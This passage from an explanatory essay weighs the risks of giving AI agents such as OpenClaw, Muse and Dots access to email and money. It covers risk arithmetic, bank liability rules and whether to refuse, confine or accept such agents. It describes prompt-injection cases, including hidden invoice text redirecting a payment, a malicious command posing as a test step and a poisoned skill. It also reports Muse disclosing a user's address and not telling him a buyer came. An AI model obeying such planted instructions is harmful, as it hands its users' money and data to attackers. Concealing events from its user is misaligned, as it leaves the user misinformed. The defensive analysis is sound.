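The user would therefore need good reason to believe that the yearly risk is below about 0.75%. Published attack rates don't provide such a reason, because they measure success per attempt and nobody knows how many attempts a given user will face in a year.

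Users can apply the same arithmetic to each permission separately. If access to the bank account adds $50 a year in convenience and exposes another $10,000, it breaks even at a 0.5% yearly chance of losing that money, however useful the rest of the assistant is. Wang does something like this informally. He withdraws permissions that turn out not to be useful, and he never connected his email because his existing software already handled it well. But he also wanted to grant more access over time, and writes that "the value accumulated faster than my caution could keep up".

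### Why a cap is sounder than an estimate

The formula treats the probability of a loss as independent of its size. This is often true of accidents. A pipe, for example, is no more likely to burst above an expensive carpet than above a cheap one. But attackers choose their targets partly by what they can gain, so a user who gives an agent more access also gives attackers more reason to attack.

Suppose an attack takes $2,000 worth of work and succeeds half the time. The attacker can expect to collect $20,000 from a user who can lose $40,000, but only $250 from a user who can lose $500, and so has no reason to attack the second user. In a case like this, capping the loss also lowers the probability of an attack. A cap does less to deter bulk attacks, because a criminal who sends one email to 100,000 people can profit from small thefts, but it still limits what each victim loses.

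A cap also makes errors in the estimate less costly. If the user believes the yearly risk is 1% and it is really 10%, the expected loss is $4,000 instead of $400 for the unconfined assistant, and at most $50 instead of $5 for the confined one. The user can also test a cap by trying to exceed it, but has no similar way to test an estimate of what strangers will do next year.

But the cap has to cover everything on the list. The $500 limit in the example is believable only because the confined assistant has its own mailbox.

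### Ruin and losses that cannot be undone

An expected loss is an average over many users or many years. A company with millions of customers will see an average loss per customer close to that figure if the customers' losses are independent. A single user loses either nothing or $40,000, and if $40,000 is most of their savings, the average understates how bad the gamble is for them.

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed a correction, which was to value money by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. With savings *W*, the break-even probability becomes

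ln((*W* + *B*) / *W*) / ln((*W* + *B*) / (*W* + *B* − *L*))

For a user with $400,000, the invented figures give a break-even probability of 2.4%, almost the same as the simple formula gives. For a user with $50,000, they give 1.3%. As the possible loss approaches everything the user owns, the break-even probability falls to zero. Other ways of valuing money give different numbers, but any rule that treats ruin as worse than a series of small losses will make the poorer user more cautious.

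Disclosures are hard to weigh because no market sets a price for them and some can't be undone. A user can change a stolen password but not a leaked diagnosis, and a journalist can't restore a source's anonymity. The user has to make up a value for the mailbox's privacy, and the break-even probability mostly reflects that value. If the user picks $10,000, a $1,000 benefit breaks even at a 10% chance of disclosure. At $1 million, it breaks even at 0.1%.

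A more honest approach is to ask whether the user could accept the disclosure at all and, if not, to keep the data away from the agent. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by CBS News, appears to do this. He would love the help, but he doesn't trust Muse or Dots with his email accounts, banking details or health records.

Some harms can't be undone, which is another reason to start by giving an agent little access. A user can keep the mailbox disconnected this year and connect it next year, when models or safeguards may be better, but can't undo a leak of their letters.

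### When a remaining risk is tolerable

Safety regulators have long had to decide how much risk may remain after the obvious precautions. British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

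Britain's Health and Safety Executive built a wider scheme on this in its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Some risks are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. Others are so small that people generally accept them without further effort to reduce them. A risk between these limits is tolerable, meaning people will live with it for the sake of a benefit if those in control have made it as low as reasonably practicable and keep it under review.

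The test of gross disproportion is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack on the email assistant is 0.5%. Confinement then reduces the expected loss from $200 to $2.50 and costs the user $300 in lost benefit. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the user would not confine the assistant, because the $300 cost is more than the $197.50 gain. Under ALARP the user should still confine it, because a cost about one and a half times the gain is hardly a gross disproportion. The extra margin is useful when the probability is little more than a guess.

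The scheme doesn't fit AI agents perfectly. The regulator works largely with accidents whose frequency it can estimate, and the legal duty falls on organisations that expose others to danger, whereas private users are free to risk their own money. But the guide suggests a limit on the yearly risk of death that is ten times stricter for members of the public (1 in 10,000) than for workers (1 in 1,000), and a similar distinction makes sense for an email assistant. Its user gets the benefit and can stop at any time, while friends whose emails are in the mailbox get no benefit and may not know that the assistant exists.

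### Is a human assistant any safer?

Wang also employs a human assistant, who works abroad and whom he has never met. She has his credit card details, his calendar and his family's passport numbers. She could misuse the card, someone could steal her computer, or an impostor could trick her. He trusts her partly because she couldn't do the job otherwise, and he concludes that "the help and the risk are inseparable". He argues that using OpenClaw exchanges these risks for others, such as prompt injection, the model's own errors and mistakes in his settings.

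This is a good answer to anyone who demands that an agent carry no risk. People delegated work to fallible assistants long before AI, and refusing software only because someone could deceive it holds it to a standard that no employee meets. But the comparison doesn't show that the two risks are similar in size. By Wang's description, the agent has wider access than the woman, since it can log in to his bank and read the codes that protect his accounts. He also runs it on an isolated machine, limits which sites it visits, and requires his approval before it sends a text message.

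Agents also act faster than people. A person who falls for a fraudulent email will probably handle one request and may notice something odd about the next. An agent can search the mailbox, copy the results and send them before its user has looked at the screen. The attacker can also rehearse on an identical agent, which isn't possible with a person such as Wang's assistant.

Dash, replying to Wang on the blog of the software company Composio, argues that a human is accountable because they can go to prison. An agent can't, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that it can't bear legal responsibility under existing US law either. Dash's point is strongest for dishonesty, because the threat of punishment gives an employee a reason not to steal but does little to keep an honest one from being fooled by a forged invoice. The threat may also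 have little effect when the employee lives in another country.

In some respects an agent is easier to manage than an employee, because its user can test it on a hundred fake invoices, give it a payment card that expires the same day and erase its memory. Wang's comparison therefore supports delegation in general, but an agent needs tighter limits than a trusted employee because it can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

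### One attack on many agents

Agents that share a model and a harness also share weaknesses, so their failures are correlated. A message that hijacks one may hijack many, whereas a swindler who deceives one human assistant has to start again with the next.

Correlation between users' losses makes the total vary more from year to year, though each user's expected loss stays the same. Take a million users, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $500. If the losses are independent, usually about 940 to 1,060 users lose money each year, and the total stays close to $500,000, which a provider or insurer could budget for. If the losses are perfectly correlated, nobody loses anything in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year all million users lose $500 each, or $500 million in total.

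Real attacks would fall between these extremes, because users have different settings, contacts and permissions. Still, when failures are correlated, a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety, since most years would be quiet anyway. A victim of a mass attack would also compete with thousands of others for help from banks, account-recovery staff and police. However, a provider can repair all its agents at once, so an attack that spreads quickly may also end quickly.

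Correlated losses give insurers a reason to charge more, cap total payouts or exclude the risk, because premiums from unaffected customers can't cover a year in which nearly everyone claims. An existing household or fraud policy may not pay. If it covers only unauthorised transactions, the insurer may argue that the customer authorised the agent.

Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* reports that American Express committed in 2026 to covering erroneous purchases by AI agents registered on its network. Registration lets the company verify the agents and issue them specific payment credentials, so it controls some of the risk it takes on. The commitment would not cover stolen email, and a purchase that an attacker ordered may not count as an error.

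### Banks and their customers in the United States

US banks have moved to leave these losses with their customers. In November 2026 Citi changed its online terms so that anything an outside agent does with a customer's login counts as authorised by the customer. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that this also covers anything done by someone who obtains the login after the agent leaks it. Citi also disclaims any duty to check that the agent follows the customer's instructions, except where the law provides otherwise. According to Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this liability.

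Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, have a similar effect when an agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its limits. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) adds that JPMorgan Chase has blocked outside agents that use customers' logins. The underlying rule is older than these agents. A Citibank card agreement makes the holder pay for transactions by people the holder let use the account, even if the holder didn't intend to be responsible for those transactions.

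How much the customer loses depends on whether the payment is legally authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that federal rules limit the customer's loss from unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card if the customer gives the bank adequate notice. Debit card customers who report late can lose more, so a hijacked assistant that hides the bank's alerts is especially costly. These limits don't apply to authorised payments.

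The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the law between customer and bank as largely settled. Under the rules for electronic transfers, customers who give their credentials to an agent are presumed to authorise its payments, even those that go beyond what they intended. They stay responsible until they tell the bank that they have withdrawn the agent's permission, so a user who suspects the agent has been hijacked should both switch it off and call the bank at once. With wire transfers, a customer is generally bound if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith. Credit card holders have more recourse, because they can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

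Others consider the matter less settled. 송 relays the view that no court or regulator appears to have tested this reading on AI agents, and that the official examples involve people such as relatives and colleagues. Goodwin's reading seems strong when an agent exceeds its instructions. It is weaker when a thief uses a password that the agent leaked, because under the official commentary on the transfer rules, a payment is unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access by fraud. Federal law also prevents customers from signing away their rights under those rules, so Citi's clause on hacked agents is easier to challenge than its clause on mistakes.

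California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly, PYMNTS reported on 8 December in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Officials also think the law may need clarifying, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Albu also describes a commercial motive for the banks' caution: agents could move idle money into accounts that pay interest, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn none. Because of this motive, the banks' restrictions are poor evidence of how dangerous agents are.

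### A British invoice that fits neither refund rule

Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, gives an example close to the plumber's bill. A very small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the invoice.

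British rules offer two ways to recover the money. Banks must refund payments to which the payer did not consent, but the payer can consent in advance, and the owner let the agent pay invoices. A separate scheme, in force since October 2024, refunds victims who authorised a transfer because a fraudster deceived them. It covers businesses of this size, but it defines the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software.

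Abbasova suggests that the scope of the consent may matter. Permission to pay existing suppliers at verified account numbers is narrower than permission to choose recipients. A user who has set the narrower limit is less likely to have a payment go to a new account, and has a better argument that any such payment was unauthorised.

### Claims against the provider

Bill Demchak, chief executive of the US bank PNC, wants AI developers to be held responsible for agents' payment errors (The Korea Daily). His bank would benefit, but there is a sound argument for his position. Developers can do more than customers to make a model resist hijacking, and they would have a stronger reason to do it if they paid for the failures.

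Existing law gives users little certainty of recovering money this way. Goodwin says that statutes don't resolve a dispute between a user and an agent's provider over whether the agent exceeded its authority. Courts would have to look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. It is also unclear how they will apply product liability and agency law to AI, according to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*

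Contracts can narrow a claim further, because terms for consumer software commonly limit the provider's liability to a small sum, often linked to what the customer has paid. If the limit were one year's fees, a user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, far less than the $40,000 in the example. People who run free software such as OpenClaw may have no paid provider to claim against except the company that supplies the model.

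PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Visa now requires companies that provide agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of the transaction. Goodwin notes that following such rules doesn't protect a provider from its customers' claims. A user's best evidence may be a saved copy of their instructions and limits.

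### People who never agreed to the risk

Much of the possible harm falls on people who had no part in the decision to use the agent. For example, a user's mailbox might contain a friend's letter about a divorce and a client's contract. If an attacker copies them, the friend and the client lose their privacy, even though they never benefited from the agent. If the attacker also emails the client new bank details from the user's real address, the client may send their payment to the attacker.

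If the scheme covers them, a British client in that position might have a clearer right to a refund than the business in Abbasova's example, because the fraudster deceived a person. The friend has no comparable way to get compensation and may never learn of the theft.

A user who counts only their own losses will therefore underestimate *L*. With the invented figures, adding $20,000 for harm to other people lowers the break-even probability from 2.5% to about 1.7%. Adding a dollar amount is still an incomplete answer, because the user is putting a price on other people's secrets without asking them. The user can keep other people's confidential messages out of the assistant's reach, or at least ask the senders first.

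## The case for refusing such agents, confining them or accepting the risk

Specialists generally accept that an attacker will sometimes hijack one of these agents, but they disagree about what a user should do. Some security experts advise against using the agents at all. Government cyber agencies would allow them only for work where a failure does little harm. Several developers argue that the risk is now low enough for most people to accept.

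### Refusing to use them

In *Why Trying to Secure OpenClaw is Ridiculous*, on the blog of the security company Aikido, Dania Durnas argues that the only safe choice is not to use OpenClaw. To be helpful, an assistant has to read emails, documents and web pages, any of which can contain an attacker's instructions. A user can put it in a sandbox and take away its internet access and autonomy, but she argues that this only recreates ChatGPT with more work.

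Durnas lists nine protective measures and says that OpenClaw is nearly useless once a user adopts them all. About five of the nine place almost no burden on the owner, including keeping logs, replacing access keys every 90 days and requiring a token for each connection. But those five mainly keep intruders out of the program or help the owner investigate afterwards, and an email can still mislead the model. The measures that limit the harm from a hijacking, such as turning off the browser and keeping sensitive data off the machine, also remove the most function. Her argument therefore holds for prompt injection but is too sweeping for OpenClaw's security in general.

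She also mentions a 28-page hardening guide. Someone who follows all of it may feel safe enough to connect accounts they would otherwise have kept from the agent. But Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, told longform.social that OpenClaw's guardrails are "new, unproven, and have already been circumvented by researchers". He advises corporate security chiefs to prohibit the program. The advisory firm Gartner called its risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026).

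Guides also go out of date. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, says AI companies have engineers working around the clock on new features, which makes it very hard for security researchers to keep up.

The case for refusal would fail if a confined agent could still do most of what its user wanted. Users could test this by running a month of their requests under the restrictions and counting how many the agent completed. No one appears to have done this for a personal assistant. Coding agents weaken the case for refusal, because they can do much of their work inside a sandbox.

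If everyone refused to use such agents, researchers would also learn less about how they fail. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that the average user might want to stay away from OpenClaw. But he is glad that hobbyists are trying it first, because their failures will teach researchers a lot before companies depend on such systems.

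### Warnings about Muse and Dots

Most of these warnings date from early 2026 and concern OpenClaw, which leaves much of the protection to its users. Hed Kovetz, who won't give Muse or Dots access to his email or bank, told CBS News that leading companies had rushed such products out without sufficient security. He still sees great commercial value in them and advises consumers to be discreet about what they share. He refuses them access only to sensitive accounts, which in practice is close to confining them.

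Early experience with Muse gives him some support. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the man's home address. The buyer drove half an hour and left with nothing, because Muse never told the man that anyone had come. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws through which one malicious web page could expose a user's private chats.

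The keyboard sale was an honest mistake, and the chain of flaws was a security failure. Neither proves that Meta rushed, because months of further testing might have missed both.

### Confining them to low-risk work

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since it may be better to simplify or drop a low-value process.

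The agencies illustrate their concern with the example of a company that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, the company gives the agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. This doesn't set off an alarm because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work.

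The agencies also doubt that anyone can yet measure how secure an agent is. Small changes in wording can alter test results, and tests cover only part of what happens in real use. The agencies say these problems can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Those priorities are reasonable when nobody knows how likely an attack is.

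The guidance allows an agent's autonomy to grow in stages:

1. The organisation starts with a clearly defined, low-risk task and restricts the agent's tools and data to match.
2. People monitor the work and approve any action that would have a high impact or be hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in it.
3. The organisation evaluates the agent continuously and widens its access or independence a little at a time.
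4. If the agent fails, the organisation takes some of that access away again. Unexpected behaviour should trigger automatic restrictions.

The agent must not be able to change its own privileges or move itself from low-risk to riskier work. The owner of the email assistant could first let it draft replies to forwarded messages, then let it pay one regular supplier, and add others later.

The guidance sets no measurable threshold for moving to the next stage, and good performance is better evidence about some risks than others. Three months of correctly handled invoices are little evidence that an agent can resist hijacking, because perhaps nobody tried to hijack it. Each increase in access therefore needs its own worst-case check, however well the last stage went.

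The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, so it doesn't directly address households. A household that followed it would not connect an agent to a main mailbox containing medical letters and password-reset messages, which is a common use of Muse.

### Other arguments for confinement

The programmer Simon Willison reached a similar position. After Anthropic published its test results in August 2026, he wrote that he wanted to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He imagined a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command is really a malicious program that steals all the data it can reach. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this, because the command looks like an ordinary step. Keeping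 valuable data out of the agent's reach would limit what the program could steal.

In 2025 Willison said he got "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he was deeply concerned about the risks.

Ross McKerchar of Sophos doubts that OpenClaw can be both safe and productive, but he doesn't think refusal is enough, because employees who hear "no" without an alternative often ignore the policy. He recommends a list of approved AI tools and a way for people to experiment with new ones. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore credits such agents with "real productivity benefits" but warns of serious risks and refers readers to the precautions in IMDA's case study.

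The case for confinement would be weaker if attackers could usually get around the limits, because confinement would then give users false confidence, as a long hardening guide can. The gaps that researchers found in 2026 show that the limits sometimes fail, but not that they usually do. Confinement would also be hard to justify if default settings withstood well-funded attackers for several years, because users would then be giving up useful work for very little added protection.

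### Accepting a measured risk

Anthropic argues for accepting the risk by comparing auto mode with what people do now. When it announced the new default, it wrote, "On every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review." A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that they should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

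If most users approve nearly every command, an automated check that catches more of the dangerous ones than they do is an improvement, even though it misses some. Anthropic also says that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, though keen or prolific programmers may have adopted it first.

Anthropic ends the announcement more cautiously, saying that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible, even though people missed most of the dangerous commands in an experiment. The experiment didn't test this kind of review, in which someone sits down to examine one important change rather than answering a fiftieth prompt.

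Anthropic's comparison is less useful to someone who has never used an agent. A programmer who already runs one can choose between approving its commands and letting auto mode check them, but for someone thinking of connecting an agent to their email for the first time, the alternative is to read the mail themselves. Evidence that an automated check works better than a tired reviewer doesn't show that an email assistant is safer than no assistant.

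OpenAI likewise implies that ordinary users can accept the risk, since it considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most of them. Yet it calls prompt injection "an open challenge for agent security" in a post about its Atlas browser, though The Decoder reports that the company is "optimistic" about reducing the risk over time.

Meta confines its agent, Muse, and accepts the risk that remains. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) explains that the company designed the system assuming that Muse may be under attack. The harness and the tools it runs are in an isolated part of a cloud computer. Sentinel checks what Muse sends out, and Muse can't override those checks. Sheasha says that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but expects these limits to make them much rarer and less damaging.

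Meta also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, offering up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. That is more than a thief could take from most individuals, so researchers have a good reason to report what they find. An attack that worked on thousands of accounts could still be worth more to a criminal than the reward.

OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by Aikido, warns that "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup" and that prompt injection "is not solved". The warning is honest, but it leaves each user to decide how to respond. The program's creator, Peter Steinberger, showed little interest in the problem at first. When the researcher Paul McCarty told him about malicious skills in OpenClaw's public store, Steinberger replied, by Aikido's account, that security "isn't really something that he wants to prioritize".

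The case for accepting the risk would fail if independent attackers regularly hijacked these products in their default settings, or if people who used them lost more money and data than similar people who didn't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison of losses for Muse or Dots, which are only a few months old.

### How low the attack rates are

The factual dispute is narrower than it appears. In a test Anthropic commissioned, no attacks on its models succeeded, while Google DeepMind's attackers sometimes hijacked even the most resistant model in their study. The results conflict only if someone treats Anthropic's as evidence about determined attackers who can adapt.

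Some developers concede that their models are vulnerable to skilled and persistent attackers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the model behind the Meta AI chatbot, says that the model is susceptible to adaptive attacks when it works as an agent, "like many peer models". The argument for accepting the risk therefore depends partly on a belief that most users will never face such an attacker. That belief is plausible for now but could become outdated quickly, since software can do more and more of the attacker's work.

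The independent confirmation that Willison wants would be most useful if outsiders could attack the complete product, adapt their attacks to its defences and publish what they found. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because the software around it can contain a chain of flaws like the one in Muse.

### Perfect security or better than current practice

Durnas judges OpenClaw by whether a user can make it "fully safe", and concludes that this is impossible. Few of her opponents would disagree with that conclusion. McKerchar points out that security specialists have always worked with imperfect systems. For example, there is no universally accepted test for identifying malicious software, yet companies block enough of it to keep operating. He thinks the only sane response to agents is to find an acceptable way to manage their risk.

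Anthropic compares auto mode with an average user. That standard is too low for a careful user, who could be worse off with a check that is only better than average. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, set a higher long-term goal when the company launched its Atlas browser. He wrote that people should be able to trust the agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware person, Fortune (2025) reported.

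The right standard depends on what the user could lose. Improving on current practice is enough for a programmer whose work is backed up and whose test accounts hold nothing valuable, but not for a journalist with confidential sources.

### Who should decide

OpenClaw leaves nearly every decision to the user. The note-taking app Notion similarly lets users choose which outside services to connect. Willison objected that they are "unlikely to understand the nature of the threat", and Shea-Blymyer makes the same point about OpenClaw's average user. A warning in the documentation doesn't help users who can't tell which of their settings it applies to.

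Employers have often decided for their staff whether to accept the risk. Adversa AI reports that the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot Market banned OpenClaw from their networks because its risks were "difficult for the company to manage or control". China barred it from banks, state-owned enterprises and government agencies while subsidising it for private firms. Similarly, Mogull wants companies to prohibit OpenClaw but was looking forward to trying it himself at the weekend. Employers have a good claim to decide because an employee's agent also puts customers and colleagues at risk.

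Developers decide for most other people through default settings, which many users never change. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, though individuals could switch it off. It kept the mode optional for large organisations so that their administrators had time to review it. Because developers are deciding for users who won't study the risk, they have a duty to set cautious defaults for irreversible actions.

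People who never installed an agent have no say in the risks it poses to them. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse's memory could draw in information about users' friends, family and contacts from among Meta's 3.9 billion users. Users who consent and developers who set defaults cannot decide for those people how much risk they are willing to take. This is an argument for rules that apply to everyone, such as limits on what an agent may store about third parties.

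### Positions that changed

Meta banned one AI agent and began selling another within a year. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta bans OpenClaw over security fears* reports that Meta and other technology companies barred OpenClaw from work devices. Adversa AI dates Meta's ban to mid-February 2026, after an internal incident. According to Sheasha, Meta's staff had by then begun testing Muse, its own agent, on their inboxes and calendars, which "didn't always work out as planned". Banning OpenClaw and selling Muse are consistent if Meta objected to software it couldn't control, but harder to reconcile if it objected to giving any agent that much access.

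OpenClaw's developers have taken security more seriously since its early months. Steinberger arranged for the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to work with OpenClaw. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had uploaded a malicious skill to prove a point and seen it become the most popular in the store, joined as lead security adviser. Durnas considers neither change a solution, because scanning add-ons does not stop an agent from following an instruction in an email.

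Willison's view is now slightly closer to the developers'. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, and says he would like to be proved wrong about a coming disaster.

OpenAI's message to consumers has changed the most. When it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned people against relying on it too heavily for tasks involving sensitive or personal data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*. In September 2026, he introduced Dots, which can read a user's email, as "an AI helper that always has your back", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Models had become harder to hijack in the meantime, which justifies some of the change in tone, but the contents of a mailbox are as sensitive as before.
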